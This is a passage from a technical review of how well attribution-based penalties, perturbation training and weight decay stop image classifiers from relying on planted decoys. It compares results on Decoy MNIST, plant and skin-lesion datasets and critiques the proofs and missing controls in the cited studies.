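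RRR had a practical advantage over counterexamples when the masks were incomplete. With masks that covered only half of each square, the improvement from counterexamples on Decoy MNIST fell from 20.0 points to 6.7, because the other half still indicated the digit in the altered copies. RRR's improvement barely changed, from 19.9 points to 19.6. This is useful but puzzling, since the network could still have used the unmasked half, which has the same shade. The penalty evidently did more than reduce reliance on the pixels it covered.

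The same study also tested misplaced masks, which marked a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the digit and the square. A penalty that works by measuring the use of the square should bring little or no benefit with these masks. RRR gained 3.3 points (standard deviation 6.4). CDEP gained 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 with correct masks. With empty masks it gained only 3.5 points (standard deviation 4.5), so CDEP's gain depended on marking some region, but on this dataset the region did not have to contain the decoy. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* treats this as a failed sanity check. On the clothing pictures, misplaced masks gave CDEP 12.2 of the 18.4 points it gained with correct ones.

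Given these results, CDEP's recovery on Decoy MNIST is very weak evidence that CD scores measured the model's use of the square, though the results don't show that the scores were wrong. The study used a penalty coefficient of 1,000,000 for CDEP, and a penalty that strong may change training in ways unrelated to the marked region.

### Perturbation training

Counterexamples are a simple case of perturbation training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction when the masked features change. Heo and colleagues minimize

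$$
\sum_n \left\{ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n + m_n \odot \epsilon),\, y_n\big) \right\}.
$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a change to the pixels, the mask $m_n$ confines it to the irrelevant region, $\kappa$ limits its size at each pixel, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the loss for the most damaging change allowed. Finding this change exactly is impractical in a deep network, so Heo and colleagues try three substitutes:

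- **Random noise** draws the changes from a normal distribution and averages the loss over several draws.
- **Worst-case search** takes seven steps in directions that raise the loss, keeping every pixel within the allowed range, and trains on the resulting image.
- **Interval bounds** give each masked pixel a range of values and calculate the range of every later value in the network. The loss then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each of the others.

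The unit from the CD example, ReLU(3·decoy + digit − 2), shows how interval bounds work. If the digit is 1 and the decoy ranges from 0 to 2, the sum inside the ReLU lies between −1 and 5, so the output lies between 0 and 5. Training that narrows this output range makes the unit less dependent on the decoy.

All three methods use the same mask that an explanation penalty would use, but none of them penalizes an attribution. Worst-case search calculates derivatives with respect to the masked pixels, but only to find an altered image to train on.

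In a linear model the difference between the two approaches can disappear. Take the earlier model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is the shade of the square, and train it with squared error. If $\epsilon$ is noise with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, then

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(w_1x_1 + w_2(x_2+\epsilon) - y)^2\big] = (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - y)^2 + \sigma^2 w_2^2 .
$$

The last term penalizes the squared input gradient of the decoy, with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Adding noise to the decoy and penalizing its gradient are therefore the same training procedure in this model, although adding noise involves no explanation. In a deep network, the gradient at one image does not determine the effect of a larger change, so the two methods can give different results.

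### Correcting a network through its activations

Bekkemoen and Langseth found another way to use a mask without penalizing attributions. They wanted to treat "the input gradients under the mask are zero" as an extra observation in their Bayesian network, but they could not calculate its probability because they did not know how the gradients were distributed. They therefore used activations, the values that the last convolutional layer produces. In their network each activation has a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so the log-probability density of observing a zero is

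$$
-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).
$$

Training with this term pushes the activations in the masked region towards zero. The variance determines the strength of the push, so there is no coefficient $\lambda$ to choose. The method makes minor use of gradients, leaving out activations whose gradient is zero because they don't affect the answer.

They annotated 189 training images, about 0.4% of the total, in their version of Decoy MNIST, which has a square in every corner. After 17 more passes through the data, test accuracy rose from 72.5% to 97.0%. A network trained without decoys reached 98.7%. They did not test 17 more passes without the annotations, so some of the increase could come from longer training.

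The share of the input-gradient attribution that fell on the squares also dropped, from 8.0% to 3.1%, although the training objective did not penalize input gradients. The four squares cover 8.2% of the image, so even before the correction their share of the attribution was no larger than their share of the area, although the decoys had lowered the network's accuracy by 26 points. With occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect, the squares' share fell from 18.1% to 5.0%.

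### Results on digits, plants and skin lesions

Heo and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of penalties and perturbation training. Each cell below shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent, from three runs. For the skin lesions, the average weights the classes equally.

| Training | Side-by-side Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions (ISIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
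| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| RRR | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| Worst-case search + RRR | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

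On the digits with a coloured panel beside them, worst-case search and interval bounds each raised accuracy by more than 50 points without using an attribution. RRR's average accuracy was four or five points higher, but it did worse than worst-case search on the hardest digit. Random noise helped much less, probably because a network can average the colour over hundreds of pixels, which cancels most of the noise. Heo and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression.

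The plant dataset contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. Schramowski and colleagues had found that networks used the nutrient solution in the background to tell them apart. Heo and colleagues masked the background in training and replaced it with a uniform average colour in the test images. Worst-case search beat RRR by about ten points in worst-group accuracy. CDEP brought no improvement, but its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 24.7 points between runs. The test may also favour perturbation training, which prepares a network for altered backgrounds.

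On the skin lesions, the improvement in worst-group accuracy came at a cost. Both penalties raised accuracy on benign lesions without a coloured patch but lowered it on cancers:

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, with patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| RRR | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 |
| Worst-case search | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 |
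| Worst-case search + RRR | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

A network that had simply become more likely to predict "benign" would show the same pattern. Bekkemoen and Langseth's correction had a similar effect on their skin-cancer network, which detected 90% of the cancers before the correction and 80% after. Higher worst-group accuracy on these images is therefore not clear evidence that a network relies less on the patches.

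Heo and colleagues tested that reliance directly for three of their methods by painting over the patches with an average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with interval bounds and RRR. The results varied widely between runs, but the networks clearly still relied on the patches. Without the same test on an unpenalized network, we cannot tell how much training had reduced that reliance.

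### Why the rankings don't carry over

RRR scored 58 points higher than CDEP on side-by-side Decoy MNIST but 31 points lower on the coloured digits of Rieger and colleagues. The penalty built on influence functions had the highest accuracy in the *Typology* comparison on Decoy MNIST but the lowest on the ISIC19 skin images, where it scored 80.3% against 88.4% for the unpenalized network.

Accuracy after a penalty doesn't provide a general ranking of attribution methods by faithfulness. It would rank CD above input gradients on one dataset and below them on another. Both rankings could be correct, because a method can be faithful for one network and unfaithful for another, but then a ranking from one dataset doesn't apply to the next. Accuracy also depends on many things besides the attribution.

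Heo and colleagues point to several differences in setup when they discuss why CDEP did worse in their experiments than in the original paper. Their panel covers much more of the image than the small grey square. On the skin images, they trained a small network from scratch and measured worst-group accuracy, whereas Rieger and colleagues used a large pretrained network and measured F1 and AUC. Heo and colleagues avoided pretraining so that all methods would start from the same conditions.

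The range of penalty strengths may also have mattered. Heo and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 for CDEP. The *Typology* comparison needed 1,000,000 on the easier Decoy MNIST, because CDEP's penalty was very small before multiplication by $\lambda$. The two programs may scale the penalty differently, so the values aren't strictly comparable. But CDEP's 14.5% on the side-by-side digits is almost the same as the unpenalized 15.1%, as expected if the penalty was too weak to have an effect.

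Penalizing closely related attributions can give very different results. On the side-by-side digits, Heo and colleagues reached 72.5% by penalizing plain input gradients but only 26.7% by penalizing integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did worse even though they take larger changes to the input into account and so might be expected to measure reliance better.

### What an attribution adds to perturbation training

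Defenders of the penalties can point to the 96.9% that both combinations reached on the side-by-side digits. Perturbation training alone reached about 68% and RRR alone 72.5%, so each must have contributed something that the other lacked. Further runs with worst-case search and RRR support this:

| Largest change per pixel in the search | RRR coefficient $\lambda$ | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
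| 3 | 1 | 96.9 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 75.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 59.5 |

Making either component negligible removed most of the benefit of combining them. CDEP, which had achieved nothing alone, also raised accuracy when added to worst-case search, from 67.6% to 84.8%. Integrated gradients raised it to 80.5%. A penalty that fails alone can therefore still provide useful information during training, which is another reason not to reject an attribution method after one failed run.

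These improvements don't establish that the scores were faithful. All three attributions improved on worst-case search, so the requirements for an improvement may not be very strict. A more informative experiment would combine worst-case search with a penalty on the wrong region, or with a stronger form of weight decay. If either worked as well, the improvement would not depend on measuring how much the model uses the decoy.

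The benefit also varies between datasets. On the plants, adding RRR to worst-case search slightly lowered both accuracies, although it helped interval bounds. The combination did much better on six classes from Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs in which annotators have marked the irrelevant regions. Heo and colleagues added noise to those regions and measured the loss of accuracy. The unpenalized network lost 8.9 points, RRR 6.1, worst-case search 3.6 and the combination 0.8, which is direct evidence that the penalties reduced reliance on those regions. However, RRR alone reached only 88.3% accuracy on unaltered photographs, compared with 96.4% without a penalty. Ghitu and colleagues present R4 as a simpler alternative to combining two penalties.

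*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) reports a comparison less favourable to gradient penalties. Tao and Shokri trained networks on small datasets with masks that marked the relevant features, such as the tip and part of the base of a triangle. Their own method uses no attribution. It processes each image once in full and once with everything outside the marked region removed, then trains an extra layer to make the internal features for the full image resemble those for the marked region alone. They tested whether the networks could apply the same rule to new shapes, for example by training on triangles that pointed up or down and testing on pentagons.

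RRR beat training on labels alone in 5 of 14 such comparisons, while the method without attributions did so in 13. With 50 training triangles, half pointing each way, accuracy on the pentagons was 71.3% with labels alone, 59.6% with RRR and 83.3% with the method without attributions. These comparisons test whether a network learned the intended rule, not whether it stopped using a decoy. In separate experiments, Tao and Shokri added squares whose position or colour revealed the class, and the method without attributions again did best on clean test images.

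### How researchers chose the penalty's strength

Accuracy comparisons also depend on how researchers tuned each method, and especially on whether the decoy still predicted the label in the images they used to choose $\lambda$. The studies differ on this point:

| Study | How it set the penalty's strength | Decoy in the images used for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Typology* comparison, both decoy datasets | Highest test accuracy | Random shade |
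| Heo and colleagues, Decoy MNIST | Validation performance | Colour of a different digit |
| Heo and colleagues, ISIC | Validation performance | Patches only on benign lesions, as in training |
| Tao and Shokri | Prediction loss and penalty of similar size | No images needed |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth | No coefficient to choose | Does not apply |

For its comparison, *Typology* chose each coefficient using the same test images on which it reported results. The accuracies are therefore roughly the best each penalty could reach with the values tried, and may be somewhat too high. The strong result for counterexamples is more impressive because that method had no coefficient to tune.

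On the side-by-side digits, any network that followed the colour would score poorly on Heo and colleagues' validation images. This could have helped every method, including the unpenalized network, because they used the same images to choose its learning rate and weight decay. That network still scored only 15.1%, so tuning on suitable validation images was not enough to remove the decoy's influence. On ISIC, by contrast, a network that relied on the patches could still score well on the validation images.

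Bekkemoen and Langseth's correction succeeded even though their validation images had the same decoys as the training images, so a method can sometimes remove a decoy without decoy-free images for tuning.

Heo and colleagues also gave RRR an advantage by trying four weight decay strengths for it, while the other methods kept the value that had worked best for the unpenalized network. In separate runs with six values of $\lambda$, RRR's accuracy on the side-by-side digits ranged from 39.2% to 64.1%, below the 72.5% in the main comparison. The choice of weight decay may explain the difference. If so, part of RRR's success came from a smoother network and not from the gradient scores.

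## Why a small attribution on the training images is not enough

Training computes an explanation penalty only on the training images. At test time the decoy takes other values, or the same values next to other digits, and the penalty does not directly measure how the network behaves on those inputs. A low score on the training images carries over to other inputs only if something else makes it do so, which in several experiments is the smoothness of the network. Weight decay can provide that smoothness without any attribution.

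### A decoy that the gradient misses

Take a decoy $d$ that is always 0 or 1, and a network whose logit (the score that a sigmoid turns into the probability of class 1) depends on nothing else:

$$
z(d) = 10\tanh\big(10(2d-1)\big).
$$

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. The logit is therefore −10 at $d=0$ and +10 at $d=1$, and changing the decoy moves the probability of class 1 from 0.00005 to 0.99995. The network relies on the decoy completely. But the slope at both values is only

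$$
\frac{200}{\cosh^2(10)} \approx 0.0000016.
$$

The slope reaches 200 halfway between the two values, but there are no training examples there. The RRR penalty squares the gradient at the training examples, which is so small that the penalty is 0.0000000027 per example even with a coefficient of 1,000. The cross-entropy is also small, at 0.000045, but is about 17,000 times the penalty.

A larger coefficient wouldn't necessarily help, because a network can lower the penalty by making the step steeper. If the inner 10 is replaced with an adjustable steepness $k$, the slope at the training values is 2.8 at $k=2$, which is large enough to be penalized. At $k=4$ the slope is only 0.11, so the penalty is lower, but the network relies slightly more on the decoy, which now changes the logit by 20.0 instead of 19.3.

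Weight decay makes this escape more expensive. Suppose the logit comes from one layer of ReLU units, and compare the smallest sum of squared weights (leaving out the biases) with which the units can produce each of these functions:

| How the logit depends on the decoy | Slope at $d=0$ and $d=1$ | Change in logit | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ramp, one unit | 20 | 20 | 40 |
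| Ramp that levels off just inside both ends, two units | 0 | 20 | about 80 |
| Step between 0.45 and 0.55, two units | 0 | 20 | 800 |
| No dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gradient penalty acts only on the first row, while weight decay acts on the first three, most strongly on the sharp step. With both terms in the loss, a network that uses the decoy is penalized by one or the other, which favors a rule based on the digit. Neither term does this reliably alone.

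### When flatness at the training points spreads

Heo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small network and two input features. Only the first feature, on the horizontal axis, should determine the class, so the boundaries between classes should be vertical lines. They trained the network with a penalty on the gradient of the irrelevant second feature. Without weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical around the training points but curved elsewhere, so changing the second feature could still change the predicted class. With a weight decay coefficient of 1, the curve straightened. Interval-bound training, which uses a range of values for the irrelevant feature, gave nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

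Heo and colleagues support the example with a theorem about Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its length scales set how far an input must move before the function's value can change much. Conditioning the distribution on training data gives a prediction everywhere else. Heo and colleagues also condition on the slope along the second feature being exactly zero at each training point. This is an idealized version of RRR in which the penalty has succeeded perfectly.

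A case with a single training point can be solved exactly. Let the function have the value 1 and a slope of zero at $x_2=0$. With length scale $\theta$, the prediction along the second feature is then

$$
f(x_2) = e^{-x_2^2/(2\theta^2)}.
$$

If $\theta=0.5$, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.14 when $x_2$ moves by one unit. If $\theta=5$, it falls only to 0.98. The slope at the training point is zero in both cases.

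Theorem 1 extends this to many points. It gives a lower bound on how much the prediction $f$ changes when the irrelevant feature increases by $\delta$:

$$
f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big).
$$

Here the model draws $1/\theta^2$ for each feature from a Gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\Theta$ denotes growth at the stated rate. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is the mean of $1/\theta^2$, so a small bound requires long length scales and hence very smooth functions.

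The theorem assumes that the process has a squared exponential covariance, that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to any training point along the second feature, and that both features share one prior for their length scales. If the second feature had its own prior, it could have a long length scale while the first kept a short one, and the function could be flat along the second feature and flexible along the first. Heo and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that deep networks have no separate smoothness setting for each feature. Weight decay, for example, smooths the response to the digit as well as to the decoy.

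The theorem is flawed as a strict lower bound. The prediction is linear in the labels, so a change in the prediction that exceeded a positive bound would become negative if the sign of every label were reversed. The proof goes wrong where it multiplies inequalities by coefficients that may be negative, since a negative coefficient would reverse the inequality. It is safer to treat the result as a heuristic.

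The useful part of the claim has a simple proof that needs no Gaussian process. If the slope is zero at a training point and the second derivative along the decoy never exceeds $C$, then moving the decoy by $\delta$ changes the output by at most

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}C\delta^2.
$$

If the slope is zero at both ends of the move, the limit is half of that, so the second derivative must reach at least 80 somewhere for the logit to change by 20 between $d=0$ and $d=1$. In the tanh example it reaches about 3,080. If a network is smooth, then, zero gradients on the training images guarantee that it relies little on the decoy near those images. But a network that relies little on the decoy need not be smooth, since it can ignore the decoy altogether and still respond very roughly to the strokes.

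Heo and colleagues derive a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. When the masked gradients are exactly zero at the training points, the upper bound on the effect of moving the decoy grows with the squared size of the weights. Small weights therefore keep the effect small, but it can also be small when the weights are large.

### What the remaining gradients looked like

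For the digits with a coloured panel beside them, Heo and colleagues measured the gradients of trained networks on training images. One measure is the length of the gradient over the panel's pixels. The other divides this length by the length of the gradient over the digit's half of the image. They report the medians for two networks:

| Training | Gradient on the panel | Panel gradient divided by digit gradient | Test accuracy (%) |
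|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 72.5 |
| Interval bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 | 68.1 |

RRR made the gradient on the panel tiny, as its loss is designed to do. But the ratio implies that the digit's gradient was tiny too, at about 0.009. The network had become insensitive to small changes anywhere in the image, and the panel still had about a quarter of the digit's influence. Heo and colleagues explain the weak response to the digit as a result of too much smoothing.

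Interval-bound training produced the opposite pattern. The gradient on the panel was nearly 3,000 times as large as with RRR, but the gradient on the digit was roughly 130, about twenty times that on the panel. The network responded mainly to the digit but was still sensitive to the panel. Each pixel in the panel reveals the label, and Heo and colleagues suspect there are too many for the method to suppress them all.

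The attribution that RRR penalizes is therefore a poor guide to how well these two networks perform. RRR was thousands of times better by that measure and five times worse by the ratio, but the accuracies differ by only four points. The absolute size of the attribution also depends on the scale of the network's output. Doubling all ten class scores doubles their gradients without changing any answer, so a network can lower its penalty by responding less to every part of the image.

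Heo and colleagues say the combined method is much more accurate because it makes both measures low, but they report no figures for this. Both measures are gradients at training images, so, like the penalty, they can miss how the network's output changes away from those images. A network whose output changes sharply between two panel colours could score well on both.

### Penalizing the gradient in a neighbourhood

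R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", is an attempt to close the gap within the penalty itself. Ghitu and colleagues replace the gradient at the training image with the largest gradient in a region around it:

$$
L(\theta) = \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert .
$$

The change $\xi$ affects only the masked pixels, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. In the tanh example, starting from $d=0$, the largest slope in the allowed region is 0.00009 for $\epsilon=0.1$, 0.27 for $\epsilon=0.3$ and 200 for $\epsilon=0.5$. The penalty detects the step only if the region reaches it. On Decoy MNIST the shades run from 30 to 255, so a region of a few grey levels would leave most of that range uncovered.

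Finding the true maximum is intractable in a deep network, and Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations:

- **Rand-R4** tries several random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst result. Each try costs one forward and one backward pass.
- **Adv-R4** alters the masked pixels step by step in the direction that makes the result worse. It can get stuck before it reaches the maximum.
- **Cert-R4** extends interval bounds to the backward pass, which gives a range that must contain every gradient. Its estimate is never below the maximum but can be far above it.

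The formulas printed for these approximations measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training image, whereas the objective measures how large the gradient is. For the linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the printed formulas give zero even when the decoy $x_2$ determines the whole output. Ghitu and colleagues say they aim to minimize the RRR loss and the change in the gradient together, and a program that did both would not have this problem. For a sharply curved function such as the tanh step, the gradient at the training image is close to zero, so the printed formulas and the objective give nearly the same value.

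### Does the argument for R4 hold?

The mean value theorem gives R4 a straightforward justification. Suppose the masked gradient is never longer than $G$ anywhere in the region. The difference between the network's outputs for two versions of an image equals the gradient at some point on the straight line between them, multiplied by the change in the pixels. If only masked pixels change, and by no more than $\epsilon$ in total, then

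$$
|f(x') - f(x)| \le G\,\epsilon .
$$

This limits reliance itself, as measured by changing the input. RRR sets no such limit because it controls the gradient only at a single point.

Ghitu and colleagues give a longer derivation. They expand the function to second order, which brings in the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, and they wrongly say that a limit on the gradient "trivially" limits the Hessian as well. The function $0.01\sin(100d)$ never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. The published version keeps this step, but its final inequality, $G\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$, is still true because it is looser than the limit from the mean value theorem.

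Ghitu and colleagues argue that combining interval-bound training with RRR overlooks an extra second-order term, $G\epsilon^2/2$, which they say R4 controls. Once the gradient is bounded throughout the region, there is no such term left to control. Interval-bound training also bounds the outputs directly. R4 may still be the better method, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

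The direct argument also requires a guaranteed value for $G$, which random and step-by-step searches cannot provide because they can miss the largest gradient. If Cert-R4 limits only the change in the gradient, to some number $D$, the limit on the output becomes $(g+D)\epsilon$, where $g$ is the length of the gradient at the training image. The argument covers only the training images and their surroundings, and a test digit may lie outside them.

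### Results with R4

The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Smoothed gradients are a variant of RRR that averages the attribution over several noisy copies of the image.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 63.9 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 48.4 |
| RRR | 92.2 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 |
| Smoothed gradients | 93.3 / 85.3 | 71.0 / 70.8 |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 93.1 / 88.1 | 70.2 / 70.1 |
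| Rand-R4 | 93.3 / 88.9 | 71.1 / 69.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 |

On Decoy MNIST, RRR closes 28 of the 33 percentage points of accuracy between the unpenalized network and Cert-R4. Searching the neighbourhood at random or step by step adds about one point to RRR's average accuracy, no more than smoothing the gradients does. Only Cert-R4, the certified version, is clearly better, cutting RRR's error rate from 7.8% to 3.0%. This improvement would be expected if steep changes between the training values were part of what RRR failed to remove.

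A search worked better on text. In Decoy IMDB, Adv-R4 searches a list of known misleading words and replaces each planted word with the one that gives the largest gradient, so the penalty covers the swap that happens at test time. Adv-R4 reached 86.8%, compared with 71.4% for RRR and 50.0% for the unpenalized network.

Ghitu and colleagues also report how far the gradients could vary when the pixels change, which they call fragility. The figures are the average widths of the certified gradient ranges on Decoy MNIST:

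| Training | Fragility inside the square | Fragility in the rest of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 497 | 332 |
| RRR | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Adv-R4 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Cert-R4 | 0.93 | 39.4 |

The mask covers only the square, but RRR reduced fragility in the rest of the image by a factor of 43, which means training had smoothed the whole network. Cert-R4 comes closer to the intended effect, with very stable gradients in the square and much more variation left on the digit.

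Low fragility does not guarantee a good classifier. When Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers in the network for Decoy DERM, Cert-R4's accuracy dropped rapidly while its fragility stayed close to zero. On the skin lesions from ISIC, RRR reduced fragility to about 0.002 both on the coloured patches and elsewhere. Average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, though worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 63.0%. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that this network learned poorly from every part of the image. Heo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about RRR on the side-by-side digits.

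On Decoy DERM, RRR raised accuracy by 18 points, while the fragility inside the patch fell only from 6,742 to 5,763. Certified ranges are often very loose in larger networks, so these two figures may poorly reflect the true gradients. If they are roughly right, RRR improved accuracy without making its own attribution stable.

### Weight decay as a rival explanation

The unpenalized network in these comparisons had no regularization, whereas RRR had both the explanation penalty and weight decay. The 28-point gain on Decoy MNIST therefore combines the effects of both changes. Separating them requires a third network, trained with weight decay but no explanation penalty.

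Ghitu and colleagues noticed the issue while testing how many masks each method needs. They first removed masks from a growing share of the training images and kept every other setting the same. Accuracy hardly changed for any of the methods that used weight decay. They hypothesized that in many earlier experiments weight decay may be what "actually controls the robustness to spurious features the most", or at least that the results depend on it.

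A follow-up experiment varied weight decay and the share of masked images together. The outcome was clearest on Decoy MNIST. For every method except Cert-R4, accuracy fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its original value, though somewhat less so for Adv-R4, and did not vary with the share of masks. Cert-R4, which was trained without weight decay in the main comparison, was barely affected by it, and its accuracy collapsed only when no masks were left. The description of Cert-R4 suggests that the other methods were also run with no masks. If so, they kept their accuracy without any explanation penalty, and weight decay alone would have stopped the models from relying on the decoy.

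The results on Decoy DERM are less clear-cut. Most methods lost a little accuracy as masks became scarcer, so the explanation penalty did contribute to accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues still say weight decay plays a huge role for RRR, alone or combined with interval bounds, and they rank it with the strength of the explanation penalty among the most critical settings on this dataset. They also warn that if weight decay is too strong in a network with many parameters, the optimizer may ignore the explanation penalty.

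In the paper's main test of scarce masks, Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so a run with a fifth of the masks also had a fifth of the weight decay. The worst-group accuracy of RRR and interval-bound training dropped rapidly. Since RRR kept its accuracy when weight decay stayed fixed, much of its drop probably came from the weaker weight decay rather than the missing masks.

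Weight decay may be especially effective against a small square. In a linear model whose input pixels all carry the label equally well, weight decay gives every pixel the same weight. If the square has 16 pixels and the strokes have 100, the square supplies 14% of the output. A decoy panel of 392 pixels would supply 80%. Real strokes are a much less regular signal, but the calculation suggests why weight decay could be enough on the corner-square digits and fail on the side-by-side ones. The unpenalized network of Heo and colleagues failed on the side-by-side digits even with tuned weight decay.

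The two terms of the loss are also harder to separate than they look, because a gradient penalty can act like weight decay. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulated training data, analyses an input-gradient penalty on all features. The penalty is equivalent to stronger weight decay in linear regression, and it reduces the model's capacity to fit the data in kernel regression, a more flexible method. RRR's mask makes its penalty more selective, but Heo and colleagues observed that explanation penalties also smooth the model, since one way to lower the scores under the mask is to lower every score.

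*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) lists other ways to stabilize a network's gradients without a mask: training on deliberately perturbed inputs, replacing ReLU with a smoother function, and relying on ordinary gradient descent to limit curvature. Each could serve as a control for R4. If RRR with a smoother activation function did as well as Rand-R4 or Adv-R4, searching the masked region would have added nothing.

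### How much credit the attribution can take

Weight decay doesn't explain every recovery. Ross and colleagues used the same small weight decay throughout, and their network recovered on Decoy MNIST only when they added the gradient penalty. On the side-by-side digits, RRR beat the unpenalized network by 57 points, though the extra tuning of its weight decay may account for part of that gap. In both cases the penalty had an effect that the smoothing in the comparison network did not.

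Even then, the success is evidence mainly about the network at the end of training. When a network is smooth, its input gradients approximate fairly well how its output would change if the square were repainted, so a low score does indicate low reliance on the square. But part of that faithfulness comes from the training, and the attribution method would lose that part on a rougher network. The unpenalized network, which is usually the one people want explained, may be much rougher. In the tanh example, the gradient assigns the decoy almost no importance even though the network uses nothing else.

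Cert-R4 gives better evidence of low reliance, provided that it limits the size of the gradient and not just the change in it. Low scores throughout a neighbourhood then mean low reliance within it, whatever the shape of the function. But a high score doesn't guarantee high reliance. The function $0.01\sin(100d)$ has a slope of 1 at $d=0$, yet no change to $d$ can move its output by more than 0.02. A penalty that drives such scores down therefore doesn't show that high scores identify the features a network depends on. Making the scores stable doesn't show this either. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which presents a method for training networks to have steadier attributions, acknowledges that "robust attribution does not necessarily mean that the attribution is correct".

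## Experiments that test the attribution method more directly

When the experimenter supplies the mask, the attribution method doesn't have to find the decoy. Some researchers have instead used the attribution to choose what to penalize, and others have checked the trained network with a different attribution method or by changing its input. These designs give better evidence about the attribution method, but most lack an important control.

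### Letting the gradients choose the mask

Ross and colleagues call their version of RRR without human masks "find-another-explanation". It trains several networks in turn. The first has an empty mask, and each later mask adds the places where the previous network had its largest gradients:

$$
m^{(0)} = 0, \qquad
\theta^{(i)} = \arg\min_\theta L\big(\theta, m^{(i)}\big), \qquad
m^{(i+1)} = m^{(i)} \cup M_c\big(g^{(i)}\big).
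$$

Here $L$ is the RRR loss and $g^{(i)}$ contains the input gradients of network $i$ on the training images. The function $M_c$ marks every gradient that is at least $c$ times as large as the largest one. Ross and colleagues often set $c$ to 0.67. If the three largest gradients in an image have sizes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.60 and the mask covers the pixels with the two largest gradients. This cutoff usually kept 2% to 5% of the gradients, which is 16 to 39 pixels of a digit image, compared with 16 pixels in the decoy square.

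The recovery on Decoy MNIST took only one round. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had lower training accuracy, higher test accuracy and smaller gradients on the flower measurements, although nobody had marked those measurements as misleading.

The method doesn't identify the best network in the series. By the last round on Decoy MNIST, some networks had begun to use the square again, even though every mask includes all the earlier ones. This is probably because the masks had by then spread to the digits' strokes, so every rule was penalized. Ross and colleagues also tried the method on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, which had no planted cue. The most important words changed from one network to the next and test accuracy was unstable, so an expert would have to judge which network was right.

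Ross and colleagues don't report a run with random masks of the same size. A random choice of 16 to 39 pixels would include, on average, less than one pixel of the square, so random masks seem unlikely to remove the decoy by marking it. But they would penalize each part of the image now and then, which could smooth the network as a whole. The control matters even more on Iris-Cancer, which has only 34 features, because two features picked at random would include at least one flower measurement 22% of the time.

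Another control would test whether the gradients depend on what the network has learned or only on the image. An edge detector with no access to the network might also mark the grey square. The experimenter could train a network on images whose squares have random shades, so that it has no reason to use them, and compute its gradients. If the gradients were still largest on the square, marking the square would not be evidence that the attribution method detects what a network relies on.

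### Did the network change its rule on Toy Color?

On Toy Color, masking the corners appeared to make the network switch to the top-row rule. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) states that the dataset includes only images that satisfy both rules or neither, which agrees with the original description. If so, test accuracy can't confirm the switch, because both rules give the same label to every test image.

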